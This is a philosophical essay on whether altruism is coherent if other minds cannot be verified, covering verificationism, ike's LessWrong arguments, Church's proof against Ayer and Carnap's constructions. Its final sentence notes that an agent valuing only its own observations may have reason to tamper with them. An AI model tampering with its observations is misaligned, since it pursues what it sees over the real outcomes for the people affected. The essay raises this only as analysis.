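# Can a mind have altruistic values if it cannot verify that other minds exist?

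## The question and the ideas it depends on

An altruist wants other people's lives to go well, for those people's sake. But no one can observe another person's experience directly, and philosophers have never agreed on what entitles anyone to believe that other people have experiences at all. If no observation could be evidence for or against another mind's existence, a wish about how things go for that mind may not be about anything. Some people accept that conclusion, but many more reject it, for reasons that are not always compatible.

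A man in a café sees a woman at the next table spill boiling water over her hand. She cries out and clutches it. He pays for a taxi to the hospital and for the treatment, and an hour later her face has relaxed and she thanks him. He wants to end her pain, but he observes only her cry, her grimace, her words and her calmer face. He would not pay for a drug that only froze her face and silenced her, even though it would remove every sign that troubled him.

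Five questions about this case are easy to run together:

1. Does "she is in pain" mean anything beyond a claim about what he has experienced and can expect to experience?
2. Is it true?
3. Can he know that it is true?
4. Can he want it to be otherwise?
5. Could anyone build a mind that wants this?

These questions can have different answers. If the woman is an actress rehearsing a scene, the sentence is false but still meaningful. A sentence can be true even if nobody can know that it is. People can also want something to be true without knowing whether it is, as a patient waiting for a biopsy result wants the growth to be benign. And a human being might have a want that no engineer knows how to reproduce. The question of meaning has a certain priority, because a meaningless sentence is neither true nor false, nobody can know it, and, according to the argument that altruism is incoherent,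 it gives the man nothing to want.

Altruism here is a motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* reserves the word for deliberate help given for the other individual's sake, and sets aside the broader usage in which a mother bear defending her cubs is altruistic regardless of her motive. An altruistic motive need not be the only one, and acting on it need not involve sacrifice. A driver who slows down near children because she cares about them and also fears prosecution acts altruistically. So does a man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket and calls the box office so that someone else can have it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* describes a stricter ordinary usage, in which concern for the other person must be the sole motive. The looser usage is enough here, because even one altruistic preference (a preference, held for its own sake,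 that another being's life or experience go well) raises the problem.

Whether anyone ought to be altruistic is a separate question. An act with an altruistic motive can still be wrong, since the benefactor may be mistaken about what would do the other person good. Someone who thinks that nobody owes strangers anything can still ask whether what the man in the café wanted makes sense.

### The problem of other minds

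The difficulty begins with an asymmetry described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* (2005). A person in serious pain usually knows it directly, but nobody ever knows directly that someone else is in pain. Better instruments would not change this. If a cable carried one person's sensations into another's nervous system, the second person would know directly that he was feeling pain, but he still would not know directly that anyone else was. The philosopher A. J. Ayer compared this with our position regarding the past. It is an accident of birth that no one alive today watched a particular medieval battle, but, as the encyclopedia's current entry quotes him, "it is not an accident that one is not someone else". Knowledge of other minds may still be possible, but it would have to be indirect.

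Doubts about other minds vary in scope. The man may wonder whether the woman is exaggerating, or whether her frown means anger or discomfort. The current entry calls this everyday doubt "thin". A "thick" doubt is that a demon or mad scientist may have made every other human body an automaton that moves as people do but feels nothing. Thick doubt can lead to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists, or that only it can be known to exist. Someone can be confident that another person has a mind without knowing what that person feels. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, Broad (1925) was practically certain that his friend had a mind but often unsure what a given frown expressed. He was tolerably certain that an injured insect's writhing went with a feeling of pain, but very doubtful that the insect had anything worth calling a mind.

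People don't come to believe in other minds through argument. Broad thought the alternative too silly to need refuting. On that account, a baby studies its own cross face in a mirror, notices the same expression on its nurse, and infers that the nurse is cross too. Philosophers' arguments for other minds aim to justify a belief people already hold. The two standard ones are the argument from analogy and the argument from best explanation.

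The argument from analogy is an inference from one's own case to other people's. When I burn myself, it hurts and I cry out; other people have bodies like mine and cry out when they burn themselves; so it probably hurts them too. John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement in the nineteenth century. Broad set out a version in more steps. Another human body looks and moves like mine, so it probably resembles mine on the inside as well. My acts of will bring about the inner changes that lead to my movements, so similar changes in the other body probably come from acts of will too. I cannot find those acts by introspection, and they often conflict with what I want, so they probably belong to someone else. And because the other body's movements are coordinated as mine are, that someone is probably a mind with some unity rather than a series of unconnected mental events.

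Critics have usually objected that this generalises from a single case. Philosophy Talk's *The Problem of Other Minds* illustrates the objection with two hundred similar cars on a freeway. An observer sees a box of Kleenex on the front seat of one car and infers, with little justification, that the other 199 have one too. Ayer replied that each of us has observed many links between feeling and behaviour. But these all come from one person, so they leave open the possibility that some other human bodies have no feelings. Hyslop and Jackson gave a better reply, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: one case is enough if it establishes a causal connection, as one heated rod might show that heat expands a metal. Pain may well be causally connected with a burned hand and a working nervous system, whereas a box of Kleenex has no such connection with having four wheels. But this reply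 assumes that similar bodily causes produce similar experiences in everyone, which a determined sceptic will not grant.

Another objection is that no one could check the conclusion, even in principle. Hyslop and Jackson replied that if a conclusion could be directly confirmed, it could also be directly refuted, so the argument is no worse off when its conclusion allows neither. This seems right about evidence, but it does not answer a critic who thinks an uncheckable conclusion is meaningless.

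According to the argument from best explanation, we can accept that other people have mental states because this best explains their behaviour. McGinn, in *Our Knowledge of Other Minds*, compares mental states on this view to atoms and fields of force, which nobody sees but physicists accept because they explain what people do see. The woman's pain explains why she cried out, clutched her hand and agreed to go to hospital. The philosopher Robert Pargetter considered some rival explanations and judged them all implausible: that God controls other people like puppets, that I alone have mental states behind my behaviour, or that other people's mental states are entirely different in kind from mine. Another advantage of the argument is that it can apply to animals whose behaviour is not much like ours. The philosopher David Chalmers has written that it seems as good a solution as we are going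 to get.

The usual weakness of inferring other minds as the best explanation of behaviour is that the inference supports only the existence of some inner state that burns cause and that makes people cry out. The philosopher Andrew Melnyk argued that one can reach the further claim that this state hurts only by drawing on one's own experience of pain, which brings back the argument from analogy. A psychologist who wants to predict behaviour might accept this gap, but an altruist can hardly do so, because he wants to stop the hurting. Many defenders now combine the two arguments, using explanation to choose between hypotheses and their own experience to supply what the chosen hypothesis says about how things feel.

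### What "unverifiable" can mean

Someone who says that other minds are unverifiable may be making any of three claims, and they differ greatly in strength.

The strongest sceptical claim about other minds is that talk of another's experience is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes conceptual solipsism, on which the only mind I can think about is my own, from epistemological solipsism, on which the only mind I can know is my own. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the conceptual worry with a comparison. Explaining someone else's pain by saying that he has just what I have so often had is like explaining "it is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock. The words are familiar, but it is unclear what they mean in the new setting.

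A weaker claim is that statements about other minds are meaningful but nobody can know whether they are true. On this view, the woman either is or is not in pain, but the man cannot know which.

A still weaker claim is that the existence of other minds is merely uncertain. Broad held that arguments from analogy can make other minds probable, provided that the belief has some probability above zero to begin with. After an observation, the odds on a hypothesis equal the earlier odds multiplied by the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If someone starts with odds of one to ten that a body has a mind, and its behaviour is twenty times as probable with a mind as without one, the odds become two to one. Starting odds of zero would stay at zero whatever the body did, which is why Broad's condition is needed.

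The claim that other minds exist might be uncertain, unknowable or meaningless, and each possibility affects the altruist differently. If the claim is uncertain, he is in the same position as anyone who acts on a risk. If nobody can know whether it is true, he can never be sure he has succeeded, but there is still something for him to succeed at. His desire to help others is itself threatened only if the claim is meaningless, and even a good argument for doubting that other minds exist does not show that it is.

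### Verificationism, realism and instrumentalism

The charge comes from verificationism, the view that a factual statement has meaning only if some possible experience would count for or against it. Strong verificationism, the version that matters here, holds that claims that something "really exists" are meaningless because they add nothing to what one expects to experience. *This Territory Does Not Exist*, an essay from an online forum, defends this version. It exempts mathematics and logic, and it allows "electrons exist" as shorthand for "I expect experiences that fit a model containing electrons". A strong verificationist will not say that a photon still exists, or that it has vanished, once it has travelled too far ever to affect us again, because both statements are meaningless on this view. Strong verificationism therefore does not imply that things vanish when no one can detect them.

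Metaphysical realism is the view that there is a world, including other minds, whose existence and character do not depend on anyone's evidence or theories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality whose work the essay answers, gives an everyday reason for talking this way. He is sometimes surprised, so he wants one word, "belief", for whatever produces his predictions and another, "reality", for whatever produces his results. The essay replies that "reality" can be a convenient word for keeping track of errors even if it doesn't name anything.

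Instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools for predicting experience and need not describe an independent world. An instrumentalist need not think existence claims are meaningless, and may simply see no use for them. A participant in the online discussion *all of Quantum Physics is basically a collection of miraculously working hacks* asks what you would do differently if the objects in an accurate predictive model did not exist. It is hard to think of an answer for electrons, but the man in the café can answer that he would have kept his money if he had thought there was no pain behind the grimace. His answer assumes that "she is in pain" means more than a prediction about his own experience, so a strong verificationist will not accept it as it stands.

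### Wanting an outcome and wanting to believe in it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a comparative evaluation, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. Most philosophers take the things ranked to be propositions, such as *that her hand stops hurting*. A utility function assigns numbers to the ranking, so that U(A) is greater than U(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B. Earlier economists used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, and that older sense still misleads people. In the modern sense, the numbers only represent preferences the agent already has, so an agent who maximises utility need not be selfish. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to make the numbers represent the strength of an agent's preferences as well as their order.

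Agents rarely know which outcome an act will bring, so they also need a world-model, a representation of how things are and how they change that they use to predict their observations. The man's world-model includes the boiling water, the damaged skin, the woman's pain and the cry it causes. He hears the cry but never directly observes the pain, which makes the pain a hidden variable in his model.

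In agent design, a goal is world-directed if its utility function depends on hidden variables and observation-based if it depends on observations. Suppose a brother wants his sister not to suffer, even if he would never hear of it. Let *s* stand for how much she suffers and *r* for how bad the reports that reach him are, and suppose he believes whatever he hears. His utility is −*s*, so his goal is world-directed. Another man in his place cares only about his own peace of mind, so his utility is −*r* and his goal is observation-based. In one outcome, the sister is well (*s* = 0) but a false rumour says she is in agony (*r* = 10). In the other, she is in agony (*s* = 10) but a forged letter says she is well (*r* = 0). The brother prefers the first outcome, which has a utility of 0 for him rather than −10, and the other man prefers the second by the same margin. As long as the news is accurate,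 *s* equals *r*, and nobody could tell the two men apart by their choices.

According to an old line of thought, the brother is deceiving himself, because all desire is like hunger. On this view, a hungry person really wants the feeling of having eaten, so the brother must really want the relief of thinking his sister is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a parent who wants her young children to be prosperous long after her own death. She will feel nothing when they prosper, and she may get little comfort now from taking steps whose results she cannot foresee. The example shows that a desire can be about something other than the desirer's own satisfaction, but not how common such desires are.

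It also leaves open whether such a desire is coherent. Here, a preference is coherent if its object makes sense, so that there is a difference between its being satisfied and its not being satisfied. Decision theorists often use the word differently, for preferences that fit together. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A fails their test, and a dealer could charge her ten cents a swap to go round the circle for ever. The brother's ranking may pass that test and still be incoherent in the sense used here. If the forged letter is good enough, nothing he ever experiences will distinguish his sister's agony from her wellbeing, so any difference between his preference being satisfied and not being satisfied has to lie in what happens to her.

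## The case that altruism is incoherent if other minds cannot be verified

A strong verificationist would say that if the brother can never learn how his sister really is, then "what happens to her" doesn't distinguish one state of affairs from another, so his preference isn't about anything. The LessWrong user ike drew this conclusion in the 2020 post *This Territory Does Not Exist* and in the comments on it.

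### Why "it really exists" adds nothing to a map

In ike's opening example, someone describes the physics of a world completely cut off from ours, tells a few stories about its inhabitants, and adds that it really exists. No observation could bear on that last claim, and ike reports that nobody he asked could explain it without referring to what somebody would observe.

He then says the same about our own world. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a bowling ball dropped from the roof of a 120-metre building. With gravity at 9.8 metres per second squared, the ball falls for √(2 × 120 / 9.8) seconds, or just under five, and the sound of the crash arrives about a third of a second later. These figures are part of a world-model, which LessWrong users call a map. If we add to the map that the building really exists, we still expect the crash at the same moment, and none of our other expectations change.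 From this, ike concludes that science needs the map but not the added claim that the building exists.

A useless statement can still mean something, so ike needs a further argument to show incoherence. In the comments, he calls an attribute coherent if it could hold and could also fail to hold. He thinks "really existing" fails this test because nobody has said what either would mean. Some commenters offered answers. One was that reality is where our sense data come from, which ike rejected as circular because it assumes that they come from somewhere. Another was that existence is a primitive notion, which we can only describe indirectly. He replied that it would be a strange primitive, since it predicts nothing and no evidence could count for or against it. This part of his case challenges others to explain what "really existing" means, and it will not persuade a reader who already finds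 "her hand hurts" clear.

He accepts some odd consequences. On his view, trees do not meaningfully fall in forests that nobody ever visits, and if I roll a six and then lose every trace of the result, the statement that I rolled a six becomes meaningless.

In a follow-up post that September, *The Short Case for Verificationism*, ike offered a different argument. It relies on what the physicist Max Tegmark calls the level IV multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists. The steps are:

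- Such a multiverse is possible, and if it is possible, we cannot know that we are not in it.
- If we are in it, each of us exists at once in worlds where a given existence claim is true and in worlds where it is false, which makes the claim meaningless.
- So we could know that existence claims are meaningful only if we could know that we are not in the multiverse.
- We cannot know that, so we cannot know that existence claims are meaningful.

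If the argument is right, the man in the café exists both in worlds where the woman's hand hurts and in worlds where she is an automaton. ike states the argument in words he considers meaningless because he means it as a reductio. He says that anyone who dismisses the premises as meaningless has conceded his point.

One commenter objected that this shows only that we can't know verificationism to be false. That seems right, and being unsure whether a preference makes sense is not enough to show that it is incoherent. The second step is also doubtful. Suppose two people with exactly the same experiences sit in identical sealed rooms, and a clock hangs outside one of the rooms. If they are two people, then "there is a clock outside" is true when one of them says it and false when the other does. Each has made a definite claim, though neither knows which of the two he is. ike's argument requires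 counting them as a single observer in two places. He does so because neither could tell the difference from the inside, but this is a theory of personal identity, and another commenter pointed out that the multiverse does not provide one. The argument is also awkward in the case of altruism, because a multiverse that contained every possible scalded hand would contain a great deal of other people's pain.

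### The argument in five premises

The following is a reconstruction from ike's essay and comments, since he never lays out his reasoning about altruism step by step. It fills the gaps in his favour.

1. A preference is coherent only if its object is meaningful.
2. A claim about what exists is meaningful only if it constrains what someone can expect to experience.
3. An altruistic preference has other people's experiences as its object.
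4. Claims about those experiences, as distinct from claims about behaviour, constrain no expectation.

It follows that altruistic preferences are incoherent. A fifth premise extends the conclusion to the building of minds:

5. Nobody can configure a mind to pursue an incoherent goal.

So nobody can build an altruistic mind.

Premise 1 allows people to want things they cannot get. In the comments on *This Territory Does Not Exist*, ike says he could coherently want a unicorn, even though he cannot get one. He could not coherently want to have a unicorn and not have it at the same time. Nor could he coherently want one plus one to equal "blrgh", because "blrgh" means nothing, so no state of affairs would satisfy him. He thinks the altruist's wish is meaningless in the same way.

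Premise 3 comes from the man in the café, who would not have paid for a drug that only froze the woman's face. The defender of premise 4 compares two maps. Both predict that boiling water on a hand leads to damaged skin, a cry and a grimace, but only one includes the pain. The man could draw the same expectations from either map, so the pain, which is what he cares about, makes no difference to what he expects. Premise 4 can look false because anyone who believes that the woman is in pain expects her to cry out, but the map without pain also predicts the cry.

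For premise 5, ike gives little argument beyond saying that someone could configure such a mind if the goal were coherent. One possible defence is that a designer who builds something to pursue a goal has to make it favour some outcomes over others, and a meaningless goal does not rank outcomes as better or worse. But the premise also covers minds that nobody designed. If no mind can pursue an incoherent goal, then evolution and a good upbringing cannot produce one that does, and the man in the café is not an altruist, even if he believes he is.

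Each of the main replies rejects a different premise. Those who restate altruism in terms of the altruist's own experience accept premise 2 but reject premise 3. Realists usually reject premise 2 because they think a claim can be meaningful even if no experience would ever count for or against it. One commenter argued that if strong verificationism is wrong, it is obviously possible to create a mind that cares about other minds. Someone who believes in other people's pain because it best explains their behaviour may instead reject premise 4, arguing that a map without the pain can predict a cry but not explain it. Designers of artificial agents might reject premise 5 if they can build an altruistic agent without first deciding what is real. Few people reject premise 1, though someone who thinks of kindness as a drive, like thirst, might doubt that a motive needs a meaningful proposition as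 its object.

The argument can also be run backwards. People plainly do want others to stop hurting, so the wish must make sense, and one of the premises must be false. One commenter thanked ike for an excellent *reductio ad absurdum* of verificationism. Another argued that verificationism must be too narrow because some people value what is real. ike answered that this begs the question, since he denies that anyone can have a preference about something incoherent. He is entitled to that reply, but an argument's validity doesn't settle whether to accept its conclusion or reject a premise. That depends on which is more credible, and a disputed theory of meaning needs very strong support to outweigh the belief that parents want their children's earache to stop.

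### Justifying altruism and making sense of it

ike's essay is more tentative than the reconstruction. He calls the matter "a tough question" and asks in what sense it can be good to benefit other people if their existence is meaningless. He raises this while discussing a colony ship that will travel beyond all possible contact, and says the same difficulty arises for helping anyone nearby. His answer is "I suspect it all adds up to normality", which seems to mean that a correct account would leave ordinary helping mostly unchanged. Elsewhere in the thread he doubts that his arguments have any real bearing on what anyone should do. In the comments on *The Short Case for Verificationism*, he says his view hints that some utility functions are "somewhat incoherent", but adds that he does not necessarily stand by this.

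The unqualified claim that altruism is incoherent comes from a comment on the earlier essay. It is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that everything adds up to normality. If normality includes the man's refusal to pay for the face-freezing drug, then something must distinguish that drug from a real cure even if he could never see a difference in his lifetime, and premises 2 and 4 rule out anything that could. If normality means only that he will keep paying for taxis, it is compatible with the argument, but then he keeps helping without his altruistic motive.

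Altruism is also hard to justify even if realism is true. According to ike, conceding that verificationism is wrong would not produce a great argument for altruism. He also suggests that other minds might be unknowable even if talk of them is meaningful, which alone could be enough to doom altruism.

A commenter who otherwise agreed with the essay replied that altruism is very easy to ground. If it is meaningful to ask whether other people have conscious experiences, and they do, then he simply prefers those experiences to be pleasant. He added that ike might have meant that it is hard to convince others to be altruistic, and agreed with that.

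The commenter noticed that "grounding" covers two different jobs: giving people a reason to be altruistic, and specifying what an altruist wants so that there is a difference between his getting it and not getting it. A woman who wants her village to win the cricket on Saturday cannot prove that everyone ought to want this, but her wish still makes sense because the village will either win or not. Perhaps every philosophical attempt to justify altruism has failed, but that would only leave altruists in her position. The five-premise argument goes further, since it implies that there have never been any altruists. Verificationists therefore cannot defend their view by replying that realists also find altruism hard to ground. Realists lack an argument that would persuade an egoist, but they can say what the egoist fails to care about. Premise 2 prevents a strong verificationist from saying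 this.

### Whether premise 2 fails its own test

Commenters told ike that verificationism refutes itself. It holds that a statement is meaningful only if some possible experience would count for or against it, but no experience seems to count for or against that principle, so it is apparently meaningless by its own standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* recounts how the philosopher Hilary Putnam and others had earlier raised this objection against the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers and scientists who made verificationism famous in the 1920s and 1930s.

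Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Circle, answered that the criterion was a proposal about how empiricists might choose to speak. It belongs to a second language, which they use to discuss the language of science, so it does not have to meet the standard it sets for the language of science. Similarly, a journal editor who announces that she will print only reports of experiments does not contradict herself, even though her announcement is not a report of an experiment.

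Treating premise 2 as a proposal saves the criterion from self-refutation but somewhat weakens the case against altruism, because the altruist can ask why he should adopt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the pragmatic version as conditional advice that people who want their reasoning to answer to evidence should avoid statements that experience can neither confirm nor disconfirm. This is good advice for a physicist, and in most things for an altruist too. But the altruist has a purpose besides predicting well, and he has no reason to adopt a way of speaking in which he can't state it. Rejecting that way of speaking would not make his altruistic wish incoherent.

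In a reply similar to Carnap's, ike says that verificationism is an account of meaning and not itself a belief about the world. He adds that definitions are neither true nor false, but can capture more or less well what people mean. By that standard premise 2 does badly, because people who say that a stranger is in pain generally take themselves to have said something about the stranger. When commenters pointed to ordinary usage, ike answered that people can be wrong about whether their words mean anything. Yet he relies on usage himself when he expects that most people, if polled, would deny that values can be incoherent and still valid. Either approach to usage might be defensible, but he would have to explain why usage settles what "value" means but not what "exists" means.

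### Church's proof

Verificationists also had trouble stating their criterion precisely. They wanted a test that would count "arsenic is poisonous" and "electrons have charge" as meaningful but exclude "the Absolute is lazy", a mock example of metaphysics. A. J. Ayer made two well-known attempts to formulate one.

The University of Notre Dame's *Verificationism* (2011), a set of lecture notes, explains why Ayer could not require factual statements to be proved by experience. No finite number of observations proves that all men are mortal, and none disproves that there is a red swan somewhere. In 1936 he proposed a weaker test, under which a statement is factual if, together with some other premises, it entails an observation that those premises do not entail alone. Isaiah Berlin saw that any statement passes this test. For example, the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this cup is white"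 does not entail on its own that the cup is white, but it does when combined with "the Absolute is lazy", so "the Absolute is lazy" counts as factual.

In his 1946 second edition, Ayer restricted which other premises could be used. A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if, combined with observation statements, it entails another that they do not entail alone. A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if, combined with other premises, it entails an observation statement that those premises do not entail alone. Each of those premises must be directly verifiable, true by definition, or already shown to be indirectly verifiable. A statement is meaningful if it is verifiable in either way.

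The logician Alonzo Church demolished this version in a review, *Alfred Jules Ayer. Language, truth and logic* (1949). His proof needs three observation statements, none of which entails either of the others. Let *p* be "the cup is white", *q* "the kettle is whistling" and *r* "it is raining", and let *s* be any sentence whatever, such as "the Absolute is lazy". Church then builds a compound statement:

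(not-*p* and *q*) or (*r* and not-*s*)

In words, either the cup isn't white and the kettle is whistling, or it is raining and the Absolute is not lazy. As the University of Notre Dame notes set it out, the proof goes like this:

- Suppose that the cup is white. That rules out the first half of the compound, so the second half holds and it is raining. The whiteness of the cup does not entail rain by itself, so the compound is directly verifiable.
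- Now add *s* to the compound. If the Absolute is lazy, the second half is false, so the first half holds and the kettle is whistling. Provided that the compound does not already entail the whistling by itself, *s* has produced a new observation statement with the help of a directly verifiable premise. So *s* is indirectly verifiable.
- If the compound does entail the whistling by itself, then each half must entail it, including "it is raining and the Absolute is not lazy". Rain alone does not entail whistling, so "the Absolute is not lazy" must be contributing something, and it is directly verifiable. A sentence can hardly be nonsense if its negation makes sense.

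Either way, the Absolute's laziness is meaningful, and so is anything else one cares to put in its place.

Many philosophers have tried to repair the criterion. In *Relevance and Verification*, Blumson (2020) lists about two dozen contributions on Ayer's version alone and finds no consensus that any repair works. Carl Hempel, who was sympathetic to the Circle, concluded in 1950 that it was "useless to continue to search" for a test based on what statements entail about observations. He came to think that only whole theories are meaningful in the required sense, and that their meaningfulness comes in degrees. But philosophers still discuss refinements of a criterion that Carnap proposed in 1956 for the theoretical terms of artificial languages. Blumson also argues that Ayer's first version escapes triviality if we replace classical logic with relevant logic, which requires the premises of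 an inference to bear on its conclusion. We would then have to give up the rule that takes us from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". This would also block Church's proof, which uses the rule twice, but most people would find the rule hard to give up for the sake of a theory of meaning.

Church's proof weakens the support for premise 2, though it does not show that "her hand hurts" is meaningful. The sentence passes Ayer's second criterion, but so does everything else, so passing is no evidence of meaning. A verificationist who says that talk of other people's pain fails the test needs a test that talk of electrons passes. Electrons usually qualify because a theory connects them with things we can see. Pain is connected with cries and grimaces in much the same way, so a criterion loose enough to admit electrons is likely to admit the woman's pain as well. Hempel's later view has the same effect.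 If we judge whole theories rather than single sentences, the man's world-model passes as a whole, and her pain is part of it.

### Whether the restriction to existence claims helps

ike says that the published critiques of verificationism attack claims he never made, because he applies his principle only to statements about what exists, in a sense deeper than the colloquial one. It covers "The past really happened" but not "My love for you is real." The principle that such existence claims are meaningless does not itself assert that anything exists, so it does not apply to itself. And if he identifies the suspect statements by their subject, he does not need a general test of the kind Church refuted.

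One commenter called this a dodge. Another asked what was wrong with existence claims. If the problem is that they constrain no expectations, this commenter argued, then it is unreasonable to excuse the principle, which constrains none either. If ike had a different objection, he should state it. He replied that his arguments apply only to existence claims, and that nobody had yet given those claims a meaning.

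Carnap set a respectable precedent for singling them out. He distinguished questions we ask within a framework, such as arithmetic or everyday talk about physical things, from questions about whether numbers or electrons "really exist" independently of any framework. We answer the first kind by calculating or by looking. He thought the second kind were meaningless unless we read them as asking whether a framework is useful. This distinction is not arbitrary, and it is close to the one ike says he wants.

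But drawing the line there doesn't affect the altruist. "Is her hand still hurting?" is a question within the everyday framework, in which people have hands that hurt, and doctors routinely ask it. The man in the café has no view about whether pains exist independently of any framework, and he doesn't need one to want her hand to stop hurting.

To reach him, ike has to extend the restriction to any claim about what lies behind our observations, and his remarks about unvisited forests and other people's inner experiences show that he does. The wider restriction makes altruism incoherent, as he said, but it also covers much of what people ordinarily say about the world, and Carnap's distinction no longer supports it. If the reason for it is that such claims constrain no expectations, the objection about excusing the principle applies again. The multiverse argument does give a reason specific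 to existence claims, but only for someone willing to count observers who cannot tell themselves apart as one person.

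## Altruism restated in terms of one's own experience

The man in the café can try to keep both his altruism and his verificationism by giving "she is in pain" a meaning that he could check. If the sentence is about his past and possible future experiences, it satisfies premise 2, and he can coherently want it to be false. He then rejects premise 3, because his altruism no longer concerns an experience beyond the evidence for it. He can still accept premise 4. Rudolf Carnap worked out a detailed version of this idea in 1928, but two critics had raised the main objection twenty years earlier, against a looser version.

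### Carnap's construction of other minds

In *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), usually called the *Aufbau* after its German title, Carnap tried to define the concepts of every field of knowledge in terms of immediate experience. He starts from a single stream of experiences and one relation between them, which holds when I recall an earlier experience as similar to a present one. From these he defines the senses, then colours and places in the visual field, and then physical things, including my own body. Button reports in *Other minds and God* that Carnap identifies my body by facts such as that it is always near my eye and that I cannot see all of its surface. Carnap defines other people next, but at this stage only as organisms that resemble my body in size, shape and movement.

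Section 140 gives them minds. Applied to the woman in the café, the construction goes roughly like this:

1. I find that some of my experiences often occur together with visible events in my body. When my hand burns, I cry out and clutch it. Carnap calls this correlation the expression relation.
2. I see the same bodily events in her, so I assign the matching experience to her body.
3. I fill in the gaps with regularities from my own experience, about which experiences occur together and which follow which. If my burns have stung and then throbbed, I assign her a throb after the sting.
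4. I add what she tells me. At first her words are only sounds from a physical thing. I guess what they refer to from what is near her when she makes them, and correct my guesses as the sounds recur. Her reports then tell me about experiences that her face does not show.

The experience I assign to her in step 2 is one of mine because, according to Carnap, the system contains no others. Her mind does not exist in the system until I make the assignment, so I can attach the pain only to her body, and that pain has to come from my own stream of experience. Her whole mental life is therefore "nothing but a rearrangement of my own experiences and their constituents". In section 145, Carnap applies the same reasoning to the world as she experiences it, with its own tables, doctors and other people. In the passage that Button quotes, her world is a branch that splits off from my system at a high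 level, and everything in it can be traced back to my experiences.

I can rearrange my own experiences to assign the woman a scald unlike any I have had, perhaps by combining the heat of a sunburn with the sharpness of a cut. But I cannot assign her a kind of experience that is wholly unknown to me. This is awkward for altruism, because some people have never been able to feel physical pain, and on this construction they have no pain to assign to anyone else. Such a man could want the woman to stop crying out, but he could not want her pain to end.

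Carnap also concluded that there can be no minds without bodies, since I can assign mental states only to a body. He thought that complete knowledge of the brain would let us construct another person's mental states more fully than expressions and words do, so even a patient too paralysed to grimace could have a pain for the altruist to relieve.

None of this makes Carnap a solipsist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he regarded starting from experience as one choice among several, each with its own advantages. By 1961, when he wrote a new preface, he preferred to start from observable physical things to reconstruct the concepts of science, because people agree about them more readily. A verificationist who relies on the *Aufbau* to explain what the altruist's wish means needs its construction to give the real meaning of "she is in pain",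 whereas Carnap offered it only as one useful way of ordering our concepts.

### Translating "she is in pain" into behaviour

Carnap took a stricter position in *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy*, a short work that also appeared in 1928. In the part called *The Meaning Criterion*, he says that a statement has factual content if we can at least conceive of an experience that would support it or its denial, and can say what that experience would be like. This test rules out "This rock is sad", but it is generous enough to allow "There is a certain red whose sight causes terror", because we can describe what seeing such a red would be like even though nobody knows how to find one.

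Carnap imagines sending two geographers, a realist and an idealist, to find out whether a legendary African mountain exists. They will agree on whether it is there and, if so, on its height and shape. They disagree only if the realist adds that the mountain is *real* and the idealist replies that only their perceptions are. Neither can suggest an experiment that would settle this, so Carnap concludes that neither claim has factual content. He says the same of the claim that other people are conscious and of the solipsist's denial of it. If he is right, solipsism is neither true nor false, so an altruist need not worry that it might be true, but cannot take comfort in its being false.

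In Carnap's view, "A is joyful" does have factual content, because we can translate it into a statement about A's body. The translation may report the smile and the words from which we recognised the joy, or it may state how A will react if he is now in certain conditions. Carnap agrees that "A is joyful" *expresses* more than this, but he denies that the extra is part of the statement's content. Someone who remarks that a bench is small may hear a musical note in his head as he speaks, but the note is no part of what he has said about the bench. Similarly, when I call A joyful, I imagine a feeling of joy, which has to be my own kind of joy, since I know no other. Carnap says we cannot even conceive of a fact that would connect this imagined feeling with A's behaviour.

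The *Aufbau* lets me assign a pain to the woman's body, even if that pain is drawn from my own experiences. *Pseudoproblems* removes the pain from the statement's content and keeps it only as an illustration in the speaker's mind. An altruist may reasonably object that the pain was the only thing he cared about.

A. J. Ayer defended a similar analysis in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He took statements about other people's experiences to be about how their bodies behave, and ultimately about the sensations by which the speaker could observe that behaviour, but he did not treat his own pains this way. On this analysis, if the woman says "I am in pain" and the man replies "yes, you are", she is talking about a feeling and he is talking about her behaviour, though we would ordinarily say he had agreed with her. In the introduction to the 1946 edition, Ayer still leaned towards the behavioural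 analysis, but he admitted that it had an air of paradox and that he was not wholly confident of it. He later defended the argument from analogy instead.

Carnap gave up the translations too. In the 1961 preface to the *Aufbau*, he says that not all statements about physical things can be translated into statements about sense data, and that not all psychological concepts can be defined in terms of physical things. He was by then inclined to think that our concepts of other people's mental states work like the theoretical concepts of physics. Postulates and rules connect such a concept with observation but do not give its full meaning. He still rejected as metaphysical any thesis about whether other minds are "real". A verificationist who follows the later Carnap can let the altruist talk about another person's pain as physicists talk about electrons, but can no longer tell the altruist that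 he was only ever talking about what he might observe.

### What the restated preference asks for

A careful verificationist restates the wish that the woman be free of pain as a wish for all the observations that would go with this. They include what she says next week, whether she can use the hand, and what a recording from her nerves would show if someone made one. The drug that freezes her face would satisfy a crude restatement that required only a relaxed face, but it does not produce the other observations. Once it wears off, she will say that her hand hurt the whole time. So the man still has a reason to refuse to pay for it, and he can state the reason without mentioning anything unobservable.

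A man's sister may be in agony while he reads a forged letter saying that she is well. If he wants only to read good news, the letter gives him what he wants. But he may want it to be true that he *would* find her well if he visited, and no letter can make that true. Restating altruism in terms of one's own experience is therefore much more plausible if the restatement counts the observations someone could make as well as those he will make. An agent that counts only its own future observations may act quite differently from an altruist, because it may have a reason to tamper with those observations.

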